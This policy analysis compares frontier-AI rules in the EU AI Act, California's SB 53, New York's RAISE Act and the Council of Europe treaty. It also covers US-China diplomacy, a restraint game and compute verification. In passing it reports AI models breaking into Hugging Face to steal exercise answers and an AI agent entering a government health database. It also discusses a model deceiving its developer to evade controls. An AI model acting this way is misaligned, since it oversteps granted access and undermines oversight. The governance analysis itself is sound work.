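The OECD mentions autonomy in a separate sentence about how systems differ, whereas the EU made it part of the legal test for what counts as an AI system. A system therefore needs some autonomy to fall under the AI Act, but it does not have to keep learning after release. The Act covers a program that has learned from past loans which borrowers are likely to default, but not a payroll program that only applies tax rules written by people.

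The convention's explanatory report names the OECD's November 2023 definition as the source of the convention's own, and gives international harmonisation as a reason for using it. The AI Act's preamble refers only to the work of "international organisations", though everyone involved understood this to mean the OECD. California's law cites no source and uses a definition that the state had already put into other laws in 2024.

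The EU's draft law also influenced the OECD's voluntary definition of AI. The OECD's 2019 definition listed predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs. The European Commission added "content" in its 2021 draft of the AI Act, and the OECD did the same in 2023. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reports that the OECD expected the EU to use its new text, although the spread of chatbots would be enough to explain the change.

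Legislators can easily copy a definition because it restricts no one until they attach duties to it. This definition of an AI system also matters little for frontier AI, since nobody disputes that the leading chatbots are AI systems. The strictest duties depend on narrower terms that legislators had to define themselves, such as "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in the EU and "frontier model" in California.

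### Safety frameworks in three sets of rules

The EU deals with safety frameworks through a binding law and a voluntary code. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

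California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Code signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP and yearly revenue above $500 million | The same as California |
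| What it must contain | Levels of risk, safeguards, and conditions for accepting the remaining risk | The company's approach to thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and security | The same topics, "in detail" |
| Who sees it | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
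| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Link to Seoul | A general instruction to consider "international approaches" | Resemblance only | Resemblance only |

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum penalty is $600 million in Europe and about $1 million in California.

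#### Holding companies to their own promises

Neither state tells a company where to set its thresholds. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. If a company writes that it will not release a model until an outside laboratory has tested whether the model can help someone make biological weapons, and then releases it early, the attorney general can sue. A court could not enforce a statement that the company "may consider" outside testing. The law therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to make frameworks vaguer, and the frameworks that SaferAI examined already contained many such phrases.

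A company can also change its promises. Under SB 53, it has 30 days to publish a significantly modified framework and a justification. In February 2026, less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. Even if the pledge had been part of the framework it published under SB 53, Anthropic could have removed it by following that procedure.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance. The attorney general has to rely on news reports, tips from employees and suspicion. Unlike the OECD's questionnaire, SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but someone still has to discover that a statement is false.

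New York may become stricter. Its financial regulator will run the system and can write further rules. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general has announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S10456* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would also have the regulator set minimum standards for the frameworks themselves.

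#### What legislators took out

The state laws are weaker than their first versions. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required independent audits and prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53 at first required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

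New York went through much the same process. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the RAISE Act originally required yearly audits and banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended law has neither provision.

On paper, the voluntary Seoul commitments are stricter than either state's law because they include a promise to halt. The EU code comes closest to this promise. Its signatories agree to go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable by their own written criteria, and the AI Office can question that judgement.

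#### Whether Seoul made the difference

The AI Act could not have drawn on the Seoul commitments, because its text was already final. EU governments formally approved it on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies made their commitments. The code came later, and the Act required the code's drafters to take international approaches into account but did not name any. Several of the companies they consulted had just promised safety frameworks in Seoul, so the commitments probably had some influence on the code.

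In California, the drafters of SB 53 cite the companies' own practices. The bill describes frameworks as "an industry best practice" that the major developers had adopted voluntarily, but says the developers' reporting is inconsistent. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, states that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" and names Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the summit. The Assembly committee lists the bill's inspirations as SB 1047, the EU AI Act and a report by experts Newsom appointed.

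California could have copied the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023, before the Seoul summit. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs after the summit, as its deadline approached. Without that deadline, legislators would have found it harder to call frameworks an industry practice in 2025. The summit probably helped indirectly, though the evidence is mainly the timing.

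The clearest copying was between two US states, with New York taking its definition of a frontier model nearly verbatim from California, according to Cooley. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Governor Newsom called the California law a blueprint for others. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The White House wants Congress to override such state laws.

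A threshold agreed by the OECD or the network of government testers could still have a direct effect on California. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider similar thresholds in international standards when it does.

### The July break-in under the new laws

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 had been in force for six months, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the incident. The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

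- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's files without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-in, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. Only the fourth category might apply. OpenAI could reply that its models got round a barrier without deceiving anyone, or that stealing the answers to an exercise does not make a catastrophe more likely. Legislators narrowed the broader categories in an earlier draft of the bill to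 events that actually cause harm.

The EU code suits such a case better because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack, even if no one is injured.

California's SB 53 gives whistleblowers stronger protection. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on these risks and report a danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. It would protect many of the San Francisco researchers whom the Paris Call cannot. But it does not mention foreign agencies, so a researcher who reported to a Dutch one might have no protection. New York removed the whistleblower section from its law.

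### The two compute thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

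The developer can contest the presumption. Suppose a company trains a chatbot with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the training data are poor and the model is far behind the leading ones. The company still has to notify the Commission, but it can submit its test results and argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties still apply, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Commission can also change the compute threshold without a new law.

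California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is part of a definition, and only the legislature can change it. A developer can dispute the compute count, but it cannot avoid the threshold by showing that its model is weak. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train crosses the threshold if the developer uses another 2 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune it.

California's SB 53 sets two levels of duty for developers above the 10^26 threshold. All of them must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also have a framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The civil penalties apply only to these larger developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident would apparently face no fine under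 SB 53.

Business groups criticised the revenue test, citing DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. They had other reasons to dislike the bill, but the criticism is sound, because a developer's low revenue doesn't make its model safer. The test spares small companies paperwork, but it leaves a gap in the law that will widen as training becomes more efficient.

No international forum agreed on either number. The 10^26 threshold comes from an executive order that President Joe Biden issued on 30 October 2023, the same day the G7 published its code of conduct, which contained no threshold. The order required developers to report training runs above that size to the federal government. It also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered ESM3. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California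 had already taken up the 10^26 threshold, though not the biological one, in SB 1047. It later kept the same threshold in SB 53.

The EU settled on its figure in its own negotiations at the end of 2023. Californian officials knew about it, since Newsom's experts had cited it in their report, but the state chose a threshold ten times higher. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP therefore triggers the EU's strictest duties but none under SB 53.

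### The EU's red lines

The AI Act also contains the best example so far of red lines with penalties. As adopted in 2024, it prohibits:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to similar effect
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras
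- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer such things as race, religion or political opinions
- live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions

A company that breaks one of these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The last prohibition includes detail that UNESCO's recommendation lacks. If national law allows it and a judge or independent authority approves, police may search a station's live cameras to find an abducted child, look for suspects in certain serious crimes or try to prevent an imminent attack. The Act restricts searches of stored recordings but does not prohibit them.

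The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and fines have been possible since 2 August that year. National authorities enforce the prohibitions, but several governments appointed theirs late. As of early December 2026, no fine for a prohibited practice appears to be public. Companies may have dropped the practices in time, or the authorities may not yet be looking very hard, and there is little evidence to decide between the two.

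None of the eight concerns weapons of mass destruction, self-copying or loss of control. The EU handles those dangers through the duties it places on providers of the most capable models.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council adopted it on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. Governments that join must make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect equality and privacy. People must be able to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. Governments must also assess the risks of AI systems and consider whether to ban uses they find incompatible with human rights, which leaves each government to set its own red lines.

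The treaty has wide exemptions. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although other human rights law still applies to those activities. It does not cover national defence at all, or most research on systems that are not yet in use.

Negotiators also disagreed about whether the treaty should cover private companies, and agreed to let each government choose. A government can apply the treaty's duties to companies directly or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second. The treaty's duties would cover a welfare office in either country that used AI to reject claims. A private bank that used AI to reject loans would have the same duties in Norway, but in Ukraine its duties would depend on the measures the government chose.

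The convention has no frontier threshold partly because of its scope. Such thresholds apply mainly to private companies, often before they release a model, but the treaty gives governments the most freedom in how they deal with companies and largely leaves out research. It also focuses on how AI affects people's rights, so a small program that decides asylum cases is more relevant to it than the size of a training run.

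The treaty is not yet in force. In late October 2026, Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a record kept by the Dutch government, listed 20 states and the EU as signatories. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. If four more signatories, including at least three member states, ratified by the end of December, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

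Even then, the treaty would change little for companies in the EU. The EU declared on ratification that it would apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, which already bound them. In this case, the binding law came before the international agreement. The United States signed on the first day, in September 2024, but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

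## The United States, China and the case for and against binding limits

An international limit on frontier AI would cover little unless both the United States and China accepted it. In 2024 they supported each other's resolutions at the UN General Assembly. By September 2026 the United States was telling the Security Council that AI needed no new system of global governance, and China was setting up its own international AI organisation.

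### The American turn against global governance

CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* notes that the first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI a year later. The Biden administration went further, supporting the Bletchley Declaration, the 2024 UN resolution and the Council of Europe's convention. The United States broke with this approach in 2025, under the second Trump administration.

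The administration's reasons, given in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, were that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them. An executive order that month called instead for exporting American chips, models and standards together, so that other countries would adopt American rules along with American products.

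White House science adviser Michael Kratsios took this position at the Security Council in September 2025, but two accounts of his speech differ by one word. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* quotes him as rejecting "centralized control in global governance of AI", while Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025) has "centralized control and global governance". Only the first wording leaves much room for looser rules. Kratsios removed the ambiguity in New Delhi in February 2026, when he said "We totally reject global governance of AI" because bureaucracy and central control would hold back adoption (AFP, 2026, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*). He also complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue maintain "a general atmosphere of fear" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios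 at the India AI Impact Summit*).

The break-ins of July 2026 did not change his mind. That September, he told the UN Security Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI's development (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*, 2026). He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

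The administration still works with other governments when it sets the terms. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that American officials were discussing with allies how to respond to certain security threats. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) adds that 34 countries joined an American statement on "AI opportunity" in June, and that a White House adviser spoke at the Global Dialogue in July.

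The American argument is partly reasonable, because a central regulator answering to 193 governments could be slow, and some of those governments would use it to hamper American companies. But a common test method or a duty to report break-ins would give nobody central control, and in his objection Kratsios does not explain what is wrong with either.

### The White House Accord

Six days after the Council meeting, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it also includes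 protections against AI systems gaining unintended access, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, because the companies have since accepted deadlines. On 3 December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before they know which standards to apply.

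How useful the audits are will depend on what those standards contain. If a company requires two engineers to approve any test in which a model can reach the internet, an auditor can check the records to see whether both approved. But if a trial shows that a model helps novices with weapons-related tasks, the auditor cannot say whether the company may release the model unless the standards set a limit on such help.

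The Accord covers Google, Meta and xAI, which stayed out of the Paris Call. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release. Tanner's group notes that the order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or permit, but ten days after the signing the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its models. American policy therefore allows compulsory limits, provided the US government alone decides when to apply them. That leaves companies without a published threshold to plan around and gives allies no say.

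### China's alternative

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) highlights two of the initiative's principles, respect for national sovereignty and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN. China followed it with an action plan in July 2025, three days after the American one, that makes the UN the main forum for AI rules and links those rules to closing the gap between rich and poor countries.

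CSIS sees Chinese self-interest in this. Rules made by consensus would dilute American influence, and the UN gives China a platform to attack American export controls on chips. China's vice foreign minister described those controls in 2025 as "high fences around a small yard", and in September 2026 its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council about "digital hegemony". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China also called for public oversight of technology companies and for more open-source cooperation, which suits a country whose companies release many open models.

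China is nevertheless offering help with building AI capacity, which many governments want. The organisers of the Global Dialogue in Geneva received more than 1,500 written submissions before the event. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put this help first, while most other groups put safety first.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is China's main attempt to meet that demand. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will be based (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*). Eight more signed two weeks later, according to a notice republished by Fudan University (2026, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*). The 37 signatories include Russia, Iran, Brazil, Indonesia and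 South Africa, but no G7 members, and have about 40% of the world's population.

A council of members will take WAICO's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out, but in August the organisation had not settled its leadership. SESEC lists WAICO's three priorities as building capacity, matching countries with suppliers of AI, and supporting the UN's work. The founding agreement mentions safety, but none of these priorities concerns limits on frontier models. As of early December 2026, WAICO does not appear to have adopted a threshold or a common test.

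Some countries have joined both camps. Kazakhstan signed up to the American-led Pax Silica in June and to WAICO in July. Kenya belongs to WAICO and to the Western-led network of government testers, and it signed the Call for Control. If the two sides wanted to compare how they test models, a country like Kenya could host the work.

Like the United States, China stayed out of both the Call for Control and the Paris Call.

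It is unclear how far China would accept binding limits on its own developers. Researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), with contributions from staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. The report proposes a UN-centred system with clear responsibilities and notes that China's official guidelines address the risk of losing control of AI. But it does not commit the Chinese government, and the emphasis on sovereignty is hard to reconcile with foreign inspections. Russia, a member of WAICO, told the Security Council in September that each state should decide on its own controls, according to the Chinese-language report by 谭. If Beijing takes the same view, it can vote for global governance at the UN and still refuse inspections of Chinese data centres.

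### What the two governments have said together

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The two countries' leaders have since discussed AI several times. The evidence for the reported agreements varies widely.

| Date | What they reportedly agreed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
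| September 2026 | To hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents | An American announcement |
| November 2026 | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Trump's remarks, without details |
| November 2026 | AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account |
| November 2026 | Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks; no written statement |

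The 2024 statement, from a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Peru, is the firmest because the American and Chinese accounts match. It covers only the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, not the software that might alert a president to an attack under way. Neither side had much to gain from handing the launch decision to a machine, so both gave up little by making the promise.

Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported the September announcement. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) described the November meeting in Shenzhen. "Joint guardrails" and "human control" could refer to one understanding or two. Bessent's claim is the most specific of the three, but that same month the United States opposed opening negotiations on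 an autonomous weapons treaty, which would have made a rule on human involvement binding.

The incident channel could be the most useful item in the table. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese bank during a test, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A prompt call from Washington, with technical evidence, could prevent that. But Washington can't call until it knows about the incident, so the channel will be slow as long as companies can take months to report. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. According to a headline in The News International, Australia had learned of it only months later.

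### Why restraint is hard

Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause partly because its competitors might not stop. Governments face a similar problem, which a simple game can illustrate. Suppose the United States and China each choose once between restraint and racing, without knowing the other's choice. In each pair of numbers, the American result comes first, and higher is better.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
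|---|---|---|
| **The US restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Now suppose they sign a pact, and a country that breaks it while the other keeps it pays a penalty of 2 if it is caught. With a probability of detection *p*, cheating is worth 4 − 2*p* on average. Keeping the pact is better when

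3 > 4 − 2*p*, or *p* > ½

Mutual restraint is therefore stable if the chance of detection is better than even, but so is mutual racing. If China is racing, the United States still gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing, and the penalty does not apply because China is also breaking the pact.

Each side's choice then depends on how likely it thinks the other is to keep its word. If that probability is *q*, restraint is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth *q*(4 − 2*p*) + (1 − *q*), so restraint is the better choice when 2*pq* > 1. A government needs to be more than 83% confident in its rival if the chance of detection is 60%, and more than 50% confident even if detection is certain. With these numbers, inspections can make up for some distrust but not all of it.

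The results also depend heavily on the payoffs, which the two governments may see differently. Kratsios has called existential risk an ideological fixation. A government that agrees might value mutual restraint at 2 instead of 3. Even certain detection would then only make cheating and restraint equally attractive. A government that fears disaster might value mutual racing at −1. It would rather hold back than join the race, and if the chance of detection were above one half, restraint would be its best choice whatever the other side did. Evidence about the dangers could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspections.

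The game has only two players, whereas real decisions involve many companies and other governments, and it treats restraint as all or nothing. It assumes the rivals are equal, but the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the UN panel's figures, which Tanner and colleagues cite. It also ignores false alarms, which could lead one side to punish a rival that had kept its promise.

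The game also leaves out repeated play. If a country cheats this year and its rival responds by racing next year, the cheater's payoff next year is 1 instead of 3. That loss of 2 equals the penalty in the game, and the rival can impose it without a court or Security Council vote. The threat works less well if one year of cheating could produce a lead that the rival never closes.

### What verification could detect

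The argument for checking compliance with AI agreements by monitoring computing power is that large data centres are hard to hide. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that the largest training run of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

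| Question for an inspector | Possible evidence | Could a rival answer it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Has the country built a giant data centre? | Satellite images, power lines, chip orders | Probably |
| How many advanced chips does it have? | Sales records, a registry of chips | Roughly, because of smuggling and domestic production |
| Are the chips training a new model? | Usage reports, inspections, devices on the chips | Not without cooperation |
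| How dangerous is a released model? | Tests by outsiders | Partly |
| How dangerous is an unreleased model? | Tests with the developer's permission | Not without cooperation |

Belfield describes one way to check for undeclared use of chips. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that is busy with an undeclared training run may fail to answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the work it is doing.

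Random checks can be powerful. Imagine a site with 100,000 chips, of which 5,000 are secretly training a model. If the auditor tests 50 chips and the method works perfectly, the chance of finding at least one of the 5,000 is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92, or 92%

That is well above the one-half in the game. But if the site has only a 40% chance of being on the auditor's list, the overall chance of detection falls to about 37%, and cheating becomes worthwhile again. An honest company's chips may also be too busy serving customers to respond, so each failure to respond would need a follow-up.

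Hidden sites will become a bigger problem as training takes less computation. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips would draw roughly 10 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. Belfield acknowledged that the whole approach would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, and they have. Even on a cautious estimate, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year.

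A pact on releasing models would be easier to check than a pact on training them. Anyone can download an open model, and a tester with an ordinary account can examine a closed one unless the developer blocks access. American officials have already tested DeepSeek's models without China's help. But a release pact wouldn't cover models that companies or armies use internally, and the July break-ins happened before any release.

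No international body has the right to inspect a data centre for frontier training. There are many designs for such a body, and Natorski cites a review of 47 proposals for international AI institutions. Belfield proposes one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. This could persuade a country that depends on imported chips to join. China already faces American controls on those chips and is building its own, so the offer would have to include lifting some restrictions. Washington would find that hard to accept before it had seen the inspections work.

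### Treaties compared with voluntary texts

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a good comparison because a few companies made most of those chemicals, much as a few build frontier AI.

The treaty shows the advantages of a binding agreement fairly well. It has outlasted many changes of government, and a country that wants to leave must give a year's notice. Voluntary AI commitments have been much less durable. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Macron's proposal to make market access depend on the Paris principles would work similarly.

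The usual objections to treaties, that they are slow and inflexible, are weaker than they look. The Montreal Protocol took effect less than sixteen months after governments adopted it, whereas the voluntary plan made in Seoul to set thresholds had produced none after two and a half years. Members can also tighten the protocol's limits by a vote, without ratifying a new treaty. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals it covered, and by 1992 rich countries had agreed to end production by 1996. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to revise a compute threshold or a test. But such a vote can bind a member that opposed it, and an American administration that rejects "centralized control" would be very unlikely to accept that.

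A treaty also doesn't have to start with many members. About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol at first, and every UN member has since joined. The New Delhi declaration attracted 89 countries within days, but it did so by requiring almost nothing of them.

Dividing duties fairly between countries would be harder for AI than it was under the Montreal Protocol. That treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and China and India joined after richer members agreed to help pay for the change. With AI, each of the obvious formulas would give either the United States or China grounds to object. A freeze on computing power at present levels would preserve the American lead, while a common ceiling would restrict American companies first and let Chinese ones catch up.

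Cheating is also easier to detect with CFCs than with AI. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of a banned CFC. Measurements from South Korea and Japan, which required nobody's permission, later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace, and it could bring military and economic advantages that governments never expected from making more CFCs. Industry also had substitutes for most uses of CFCs, whereas a developer that halts a frontier model may have nothing equivalent to sell.

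The best form for an AI agreement therefore depends on how much each side could gain by cheating. A voluntary text may be enough for the nuclear promise or for warnings about runaway agents, because neither government benefits from an accidental war. Voluntary texts also have a clear advantage while test methods are changing quickly and nobody is sure which rules would work. But a country that breaks limits on training or release could gain a lead, so those limits need detection and a penalty, and a treaty is the more reliable way to establish both.

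A treaty without inspections could leave a country that keeps its word worse off than it would be with no treaty, because it would hold back while its rival raced ahead. The two governments would do better to test verification on a small scale first. For example, each could let the other's experts check a few declared data centres and report how many planted violations they found. Kratsios's position does not rule out such a bilateral experiment, and China could take part without giving an international body authority over its companies.
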